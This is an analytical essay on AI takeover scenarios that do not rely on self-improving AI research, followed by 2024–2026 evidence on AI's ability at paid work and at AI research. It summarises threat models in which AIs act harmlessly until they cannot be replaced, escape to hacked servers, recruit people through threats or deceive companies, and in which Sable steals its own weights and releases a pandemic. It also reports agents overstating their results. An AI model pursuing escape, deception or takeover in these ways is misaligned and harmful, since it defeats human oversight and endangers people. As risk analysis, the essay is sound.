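In *AI 2027*, people lose control inside one company, because its AI does the research that produces the next AI. Other writers have imagined people losing control in the wider economy, after companies and governments hand many ordinary jobs to AI systems. AI research plays little or no part in these accounts. If they are plausible, a takeover scenario doesn't need the inclusion assumption.

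### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control, one slow and one sudden. He thought the familiar picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong.

In the slow version, Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Machine learning can use trial and error to find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can count the votes, but this can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Companies would use AI to raise profits, and eventually much of the gain would come from manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would use it to reduce complaints, sometimes by suppressing them. People would correct these measures for a while, until the system became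 too complicated for them to follow. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

In the sudden version, some AI systems want influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to score well. It would be useful and look harmless for as long as people could replace it. Once society relied on so many AI systems that it couldn't recover if they all failed together, the ones that wanted influence would have no reason to keep behaving well. Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

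Neither version involves an AI designing another AI. AI has to keep improving, but human researchers could do all the work. The slow version relies instead on competition, in which countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily. The sudden version also needs training to produce influence-seeking systems that people can't reliably detect. Christiano found this very plausible but said he didn't know how often it would happen, and he supported it with reasoning, not experiments.

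Whether AI could take control depends more on which jobs it does than on how many. AI that made the important decisions in companies, police forces and armies could take control while doing well under half of all paid work, measured by either jobs or wages.

Christiano acknowledged that his story requires fairly wide deployment of AI, which becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected much the same problems to occur inside an AI lab. Whether events look more like his account or *AI 2027* therefore depends a good deal on how much AI progress speeds up.

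### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky, who had earlier based his forecasts on AI that automates research, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AI wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. He supposed that AI systems were working together to overthrow humanity and considered only whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would want to.

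His answer rests on numbers. He imagined an AI, built around 2036, that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely, and estimated how many copies its developer could run:

1. Training the AI takes about 10^30 operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
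4. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each.

That is more than a thousand times as many workers as Google or Intel had, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are guesses based on an earlier report by Cotra. Karnofsky set the running cost at a tenth of that report's central estimate. The central estimate would give about 32 million copies, which is far larger than any army but under 1% of the working-age population.

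Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave a comparable figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies would then match 10 to 100 million people, at least on work that doesn't involve waiting.

Karnofsky's AI can do AI research by definition, because AI research is an intellectual task that people can do remotely, but he made little use of this ability. Like the copies in Cotra's story, copies of his AI could multiply by using chips more efficiently or by earning money to rent more chips. Only using chips more efficiently needs AI research, and the number of copies at the start would be the same without that research.

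The argument also depends on the copies coordinating and finding somewhere to run where nobody can switch them off. Karnofsky suggested that they might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, or fool a company into thinking its servers were busy with profitable work. If AI already operated many drones and other weapons, it might defend a piece of territory. He expected companies to create huge numbers of AIs because it would be profitable. If they didn't, a single escaped AI could copy itself onto hacked or rented servers, with little competition for them.

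Karnofsky's argument also assumes that AIs capable of broad automation would be good at certain rare jobs, though this is a smaller assumption than including AI research. Expert hacking, military planning and weapons research are rare occupations, like frontier AI research, so an AI that could do most people's jobs might be mediocre at all three. A few hundred million mediocre hackers would be less of a threat than the copies Karnofsky described. He avoided this problem by stipulating that the AIs have "human-like research and planning abilities" and comparing them to unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. His argument therefore needs more than broad automation, even though it doesn't need AI research.

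### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI plots to take it, simply because economies, cultures and governments stop needing them.

People influence these systems deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues thought people had a less visible but more important influence because none of the systems can run without human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials might refuse an order.

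AI that replaced human workers would weaken all of these ties. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might respond as little to its citizens' views as some oil-rich states do now. Attempts to repair one system could also damage another. Government support for everyone who had lost their wages, for example, would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues expected competition to push everyone in this direction. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose to one that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, increasing the need for AI to do them. The early signs might even be encouraging, since wages in the paper's simplified model rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

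Self-improving AI research has no role in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They wrote that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", and they mentioned research only as another area to which similar reasoning might apply. The argument requires companies to adopt broad automation, measured by wages, and much more of it than the word "most" implies. If AI did work worth 51% of wages, people might still earn nearly half of what they earn now, and governments would still need them.

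Frontier AI researchers hardly affect the result. Even if the 8,000 researchers in the earlier example earned a hundred times the average wage, their pay would be only about 0.5% of all wages. If AI took every other job, the researchers would be very important, but nearly everyone else would have lost their economic power.

A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quoted the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. Critch put four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, though this is one person's judgment.

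The most obvious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complained that gradual scenarios let technical progress continue without interruption and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe their bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might start a serious political conflict long before it could.

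Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which restrained AI would lose ground to those that didn't. Jedlička is probably still right that they underrate it. The objection is also more of a problem for this kind of scenario than for *AI 2027*, because mass unemployment is hard to hide, while most of the important events in *AI 2027* take place within a year and inside a data centre. A takeover story without self-improving AI research usually has to explain why people fail to stop something they can see happening over several years.

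### Sable gains power before it improves itself

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about an AI called Sable. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recounts that Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, gains access to biology laboratories, and starts a pandemic before becoming superintelligent. Sable does not begin by improving itself, although Yudkowsky is closely associated with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

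Sable does try to improve itself earlier. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it finds soon after its escape that further training would change its goals, and that it doesn't understand itself well enough to make improvements by hand. It solves this problem three years after leaving the laboratory, when robots are already replacing a dying human workforce.

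Sable can do AI research. In passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version of the story, it replaces the weights of a smaller model that its developer is about to release and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. It holds back from building a smarter successor because it has no way to make one that wants the same things. An AI could therefore be capable of frontier AI research and still hold back, for much the same reason that some people want AI companies to hold back.

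On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explained that they chose this order because they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, not because they thought it the most likely. They considered it entirely plausible that the developer would tell Sable to improve itself, in which case the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

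Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, criticised it for relying on an intelligence explosion without defending one. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, answered that the story postpones self-improvement to show that the main argument doesn't require it. Collier conceded that the original wording was too strong, but maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is a radical jump from the systems before it.

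Collier's revised objection seems right about the story. Sable's developer uses a new training method without knowing what abilities will result, and the resulting AI can outwit its safety team overnight. That single training run produces the kind of jump in ability that comes from self-improving research in *AI 2027*.

### The case that most jobs come first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed the idea that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up research, an idea they found in remarks by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The article isn't a takeover scenario, but if they are right, many takeover scenarios have their events in the wrong order. They made separate claims about value, speed and order.

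They base their claim about value on economic statistics. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimated that public R&D contributed about as much again. Private and public R&D together therefore account for roughly 20% of the growth, while investment in buildings, machinery and other capital accounts for about half. Annual spending is about $5 trillion on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D.

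They also estimated that 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D raises it by a little over 1%. Even if R&D caused all the productivity growth that capital and labour don't explain, the R&D figure would rise only to about 3%. They concluded that AI will be worth more doing ordinary work than doing research.

They claimed that automating AI research wouldn't speed up AI progress very much. They thought the feedback loop in software would have about an even chance of sustaining itself if researchers' effort were the only input. But research also needs experiments. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the efficiency gains may depend on the computing power.

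How much this matters depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Barnett and Erdil calculated that a similar value for AI research would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the formula Davidson used to test Aschenbrenner's argument, an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which limits progress to about five times its normal speed however many researchers there are. Barnett and Erdil admitted that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

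Barnett and Erdil argued that by the time AI can do all the tasks research involves, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs. This claim about order is the one that bears on the inclusion assumption. In their view, research takes more than abstract reasoning, which AI is already good at, although many people think of research that way. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. They then had the AI model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that many required physical work or complicated use of computers.

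Barnett and Erdil hold nearly the opposite of the inclusion assumption. They think that AI able to do researchers' jobs will be able to do most other jobs, but not the other way round. They expect AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, with plenty of disruption before science speeds up. During that time there would be broad automation without fully automated research. They expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all paid work, so they think the gap between research and other work will close.

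### Medical scientists and AI researchers

The evidence about the order in which AI will automate jobs is much better for medical science than for frontier AI research. Medical scientists have to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate electron microscopes. AI researchers at leading companies do none of this. They need some of the other abilities Barnett and Erdil mentioned, such as using ordinary software, working with colleagues and keeping a long project on course, but so do accountants and office managers. This overlap is a reason to expect AI to learn AI research and skilled office work at around the same time.

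Some of the ordinary jobs Barnett and Erdil had in mind also involve physical work. They thought retail workers might lose their jobs before researchers did, but retail work includes stacking shelves.

The comparison is also uneven because Barnett and Erdil asked whether AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it automates *all* of research. The order might be different if the standard were half of the work in both cases, and AI that does half of the work in AI research may already speed it up. Barnett and Erdil answered that software libraries and coding assistants had automated parts of research for years with only modest effects, but they wrote before AI agents did large amounts of work at companies such as OpenAI.

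People who expect AI research to be automated first also answer the argument about value by saying that R&D looks unprofitable partly because other companies get most of the benefit. An AI company that automates its own research can use the results in its next model, although rivals will copy some of them. Governments may also care more about power than about total output, and research on AI, chips and weapons could add more to a country's power than automated shops would.

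The first AI workers might also be expensive. To use illustrative numbers, an agent that cost $100 an hour to run would be too expensive to replace a clerk who earns $30 an hour, but it would save money by replacing a researcher who earns $500. Research also suits unreliable workers better than a job like surgery, where one success can't make up for ninety-nine failed operations. In research, one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, provided that they are cheap to test.

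Barnett and Erdil expected AI companies to profit more from automating ordinary office tasks. They may be right about profits, but Field's interviews suggest that leading companies are prioritizing programming and AI research anyway. Barnett and Erdil's claim about the order of automation is therefore convincing for science as a whole but doubtful for frontier AI research. Their claim about speed poses a bigger problem for the takeover scenarios, because a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion whichever jobs AI learned first.

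### What survives without the inclusion assumption

If AI became able to do nearly all paid work, measured by jobs and by wages, but for many years couldn't do frontier AI research, some of the main takeover arguments would hold up much better than others.

| Argument | What happens in this case |
|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | It doesn't start, because the machine isn't ultraintelligent |
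| Bostrom's takeover | It doesn't start, because the AI can't redesign itself |
| Cotra's story | Copies multiply more slowly, through profits and better chips |
| *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* | Both have to wait until AI can do the research |
| Karnofsky's human-level copies | They could still win if they were good at hacking, strategy and weapons research |
| Christiano's loss of control | It could happen much as he described |
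| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | It could happen much as they described |

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* don't rely on the inclusion assumption, because in both scenarios AI learns to do AI research before most other work. But if the assumption is wrong, the most likely reason is that frontier AI research is harder than nearly everything else people do. That difficulty would delay these two scenarios as well, because companies would find it just as hard to train an AI specifically for research.

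The last three arguments still hold if AI can't do AI research, because they depend on how many AI systems there are and how much people rely on them. None of them requires AI to become superintelligent within months. If people are still doing the research, they will choose how to train each new model, and they could fix problems they had noticed in the last one or stop training new ones. Christiano doubts that they would, as do Kulveit and colleagues, because anyone who stopped would fall behind someone who hadn't.

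## Measured results on paid work and on AI research, 2024–2026

Researchers have tested AI on both ordinary work and AI research, the two abilities that the inclusion assumption connects. But they have usually tested the two separately, with different models and different standards of success, so comparing the results takes some care.

### Research problems with a score

In November 2024, Wijk and colleagues introduced METR's RE-Bench, an early test of research ability. It gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering problems. One is to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to predict the best settings for a large training run using only small experiments. Each problem comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, while METR's own strong solution scores 1. A program calculates the score.

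Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%. The AI agents of the day could try out ideas more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split into several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

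RE-Bench tests whether AI can improve a score after someone else has chosen the problem, written the starting code and decided what counts as success. Frontier researchers spend part of their time on such work, but the benchmark doesn't cover the rest of their job or training runs that last for weeks.

Agents have since beaten experts at other tasks of this kind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list three examples: optimising small language models, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. They also note OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving OpenAI's researchers several weeks.

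Most of the researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. Success on tests like RE-Bench is therefore better evidence for the assumption that AI will speed up research than for AI's ability to do all of it.

### A time horizon of 27 hours

METR's time horizon covers longer tasks, most of them in software. METR has a model attempt each task and times skilled people on it, though for some of the long tasks it estimates the human time instead. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

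A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on tasks of that length. If halving a task's length doubled a model's odds of success, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about seven hours.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in 20 months, and they estimated the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

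The exact number of hours is much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra, who now works there, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR could hardly determine the upper limit of its ability.

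Two outside analyses examined the human completion times behind METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the latest result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish faster than typical experts. That would make long tasks look too short and AI progress look too slow.

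Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending AI time horizons from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This should not make progress since March 2025 look faster than it was, because horizons had already passed half an hour by then.

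Cotra raised a more basic doubt about what very long horizons mean. A team can divide up a month-long software project in a way it can't divide an hour of debugging, and most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. If so, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete software projects of any size by working in teams. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because someone still has to understand the project well enough to divide it up.

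Some of the hardest parts of AI research may not divide into smaller tasks. A company can split the coding for a hundred experiments among a hundred agents, but deciding which experiments to run is a single judgment about the whole programme. The ability to complete long software tasks is weak evidence that AI can make that judgment well.

### What agents do inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to grade, and work inside a company often isn't. In November, OpenAI published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

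These results suggest that AI still falls short in engineering, not only in research taste. Watching a training run for faults is routine work. Code for running a frontier model has to be fast and correct across many chips, and agents usually failed at the complex versions of this coding task. If OpenAI's hours are human working hours, like METR's, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

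Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success. He used models' overall benchmark scores to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He concluded that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them, including *AI 2027*, greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

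Naam is probably right that real work is harder than benchmark tasks, but the size of the gap is misleading. Some of the tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible, because the idea is wrong or the necessary data doesn't exist. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. An agent slightly worse than perfect would have no 80% horizon, even though it could do nearly every task that can be done.

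Anthropic has published less about its agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Like the measures of research effort at OpenAI, this estimate is evidence about speed-up but doesn't show which parts of a researcher's job AI can do.

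### Research without a score

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

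The first result is especially relevant because designing a test of AI is itself AI research. It would be more informative with a human comparison, since METR's researchers might also reject most of their colleagues' first ideas. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level than in coding.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reported a more direct test of originality. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had already seen the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

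The models could test their ideas by running experiments, so they probably didn't fail for lack of feedback. They apparently had trouble finding a good idea when each attempt took a lot of resources. But the comparison is also demanding, because it uses a human method that succeeded and leaves out researchers whose ideas failed. A typical researcher at a leading company, given the same problem and budget, might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The test covers one method, and the models didn't have to decide that training methods were worth working on.

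Kirgis and colleagues gave agents something closer to a complete project. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. They describe the first paper as being about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was about detecting when changes in a table's data make a model's predictions unreliable.

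The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a further budget for chips, and web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the paper as conference reviewers would. They had already spent months on the question, so they could spot weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The best individual grade was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the paper on personas. The graders complained of poorly chosen data and of conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

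The agents' failures are more informative than their grades. The agents proposed directions similar to those the authors had taken, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their model-usage budget, despite encouragement to spend more, and ignored instructions on paper length.

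The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the authors later complained about. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to change the research.

The agents had some research taste. They could suggest sensible hypotheses, and an AI reviewer could recognise a bad paper. But they failed at deciding what to do next, especially when they should have started again. Some of their other failures, such as leaving money unspent, look more like bad project management than a lack of scientific insight, and developers may find those easier to train away.

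Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The human authors had months, compared with the agents' six days, although the agents finished early. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet reported results for newer models. The projects were academic, so they left out the enormous training runs of frontier research, as well as the first step of choosing a question.

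Other developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who didn't know the papers' origin. Kirgis and colleagues mention two that were accepted in 2025: one from Sakana's AI Scientist at a conference workshop, and one from Intology's Zochi in the main proceedings of a language-research conference. They consider this weak evidence, partly because papers are cheap to generate and a developer can report only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

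The strongest evidence that success with checkable answers might carry over to open-ended research comes from mathematics. In October 2026, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December, djbinder counted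 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. These results make it hard to maintain that AI can't have original ideas. But mathematicians had already chosen the problems, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI can cheaply discard thousands of failed attempts and know when one succeeds. AI researchers often need an expensive experiment to test an idea, and an idea that passes may still not work in a larger model. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The proofs therefore make it more plausible that AI could solve hard research problems once someone has stated them precisely, but they provide little evidence that it can choose the problems.

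### Two tests of paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering design. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

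At launch, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The tasks behind these scores come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the AI doesn't have to find out what a client wants or notice that something needs doing. OpenAI also chose occupations that consist mostly of computer work. A score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 83% of jobs. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of US wages. An AI that could do only those jobs, even perfectly, would fall well short of broad automation measured by wages. The 44 occupations include software developers but not AI researchers.

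The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

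That score is older than any of 2026's models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The index also has a larger share of design and multimedia work than the economy does. Like GDPval, it leaves out physical work, and it also excludes projects that require teamwork or much discussion with the client.

High scores on tasks are compatible with low scores on projects, so the two tests don't contradict each other. Suppose a project has 20 steps, an AI has an 83% chance of doing each one well enough, and one bad step ruins the whole project. The AI would complete only 2.4% of such projects (0.83^20). Real steps aren't independent, and an AI can sometimes correct its mistakes, so this only illustrates how quickly small failure rates compound.

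### Use and employment

AI's effects on employment have been small so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *HRD America*, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published in *Fortune* in December, reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one worker in 770 in a labour force of 160 million. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres had 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend implied.

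AI use is more widespread but mostly light. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in the same *Fortune* article, a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

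None of this shows that AI can't do the work. A hospital may need new software, legal advice and months of testing before it uses an AI that already reads scans well. Companies can also replace people slowly by not filling vacancies, so there are no layoffs to count. If an insurer's claims staff left at a rate of 10% a year and it didn't replace them, it would still employ about half of them after seven years, even if AI could have done all their jobs from the start.

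Usage figures can also overstate what AI is able to do, because an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user just as much as one who gives it half of their job. Layoffs attributed to AI can be misleading in the same way, since a company that cuts staff for some other reason may prefer to say AI was the cause.

AI companies face unusually few of these delays. Their employees understand the technology and already work on computers, and the companies can change their own procedures without asking a regulator. If an accounting firm and an AI company had equally capable agents, the AI company would probably use them much more. Heavy use of AI in AI research is therefore not good evidence that AI is better at research than at accounting.

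### Which ability is ahead?

The results look less confusing when short, well-defined tasks are separate from complete projects.

| Kind of work | Short or well-defined tasks | Complete projects |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work on computers | Experts judged 83% of GPT-5.4's work as good as a professional's, or better (March 2026) | Manus completed 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably (October 2025) |
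| AI research | Public models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation (November 2026) | The original authors rejected both of the papers that agents wrote (mid-2026) |

In both paid work and AI research, AI does well when someone has defined the task and badly when it has to run a whole project. This difference is much larger than the difference between the two kinds of work. The dates and standards vary too much to show which kind AI does better. Failing to write a paper for a top conference is also much less serious than failing to satisfy a freelance client, because most people couldn't write the paper either.

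AI is probably further ahead in the engineering part of AI research than in paid work as a whole, because paid work includes many physical jobs and AI companies have concentrated on coding. But OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex inference code is a reason not to call engineering for frontier systems solved. AI seems to be worse at research taste, the other part of AI research, than at either engineering or the well-defined office tasks in GDPval.

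Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, emphasised engineering in his newsletter, Import AI. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, and argues that AI can now automate a major component of AI research. In the newsletter's later reply to a reader, Clark admitted there was little evidence that AI could produce insights that change a whole field. He argued that better engineering would bring large changes even if AI's research ability hardly improved.

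That may well be true, and it would support the speed-up assumption. The parts of research that AI can't do matter most for the inclusion assumption, and the same standard applies to other jobs. An AI that drafts perfect contracts but can't tell when a client is lying can't do a lawyer's job. GDPval therefore probably overstates AI's progress towards broad automation, for much the same reason that coding tests overstate its progress towards automated research.

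### What a direct test would need

A direct test of the inclusion assumption would score the same models on both kinds of work, with the same tools and comparable budgets.

For paid work, the test would need two random samples of jobs from the whole economy, including cleaning, nursing and construction. One would choose jobs in proportion to the number of people who do them, and the other in proportion to their wages. The AI would have to do each job for weeks or months, dealing with customers, unclear instructions and its own mistakes, and match an ordinary worker. A robot would have to do the physical parts.

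For AI research, a test would need to give the models whole projects at a leading company, from choosing the question to judging whether a result would hold in a much larger model. The company's own researchers would do comparable projects with the same number of chips. Graders wouldn't know who had done which project, and they would wait long enough to see which results proved useful.

The test would also need many more than two projects. An AI with a 50% chance of success on each project would fail both a quarter of the time, so two failures can't rule out fairly high ability. Thirty failures in a row would be strong evidence that its success rate was below 10%. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each agent's use of the model. At that rate, thirty attempts would cost $90,000, not including chips. Experts' time would be the bigger problem, since grading one project properly takes days.

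Such a test would be useful even before any model reaches broad automation. Researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models and see whether success at research rises with the share of jobs that AI can do. If that share grew from 10% to 40% while models still failed every research project, the inclusion assumption would look doubtful. If both rose together, the assumption would look more plausible, though the result would be hard to interpret if developers had trained the models specifically for research. To find out whether general ability is enough, researchers would also need to test a model without that training, and leading companies have little reason to build one.

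## Revised forecasts and company statements, December 2025 to December 2026

Without a direct test, forecasters have to estimate when AI will be able to do a frontier researcher's whole job. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its estimates later by years. By November 2026 it had moved them earlier again, to 2027, mainly because of evidence from inside one company.

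### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate forecasts behind *AI 2027* with a single model in three stages:

1. *Automating coding.* This stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of its computing power. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that the forecasters guess is enough. It adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research.
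2. *Automating research taste.* This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the company's best human at choosing and interpreting experiments and makes all the human researchers unnecessary. It doesn't also have to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, as in *AI 2027*.
3. *The intelligence explosion.* AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, or progress fades until the company gets more chips.

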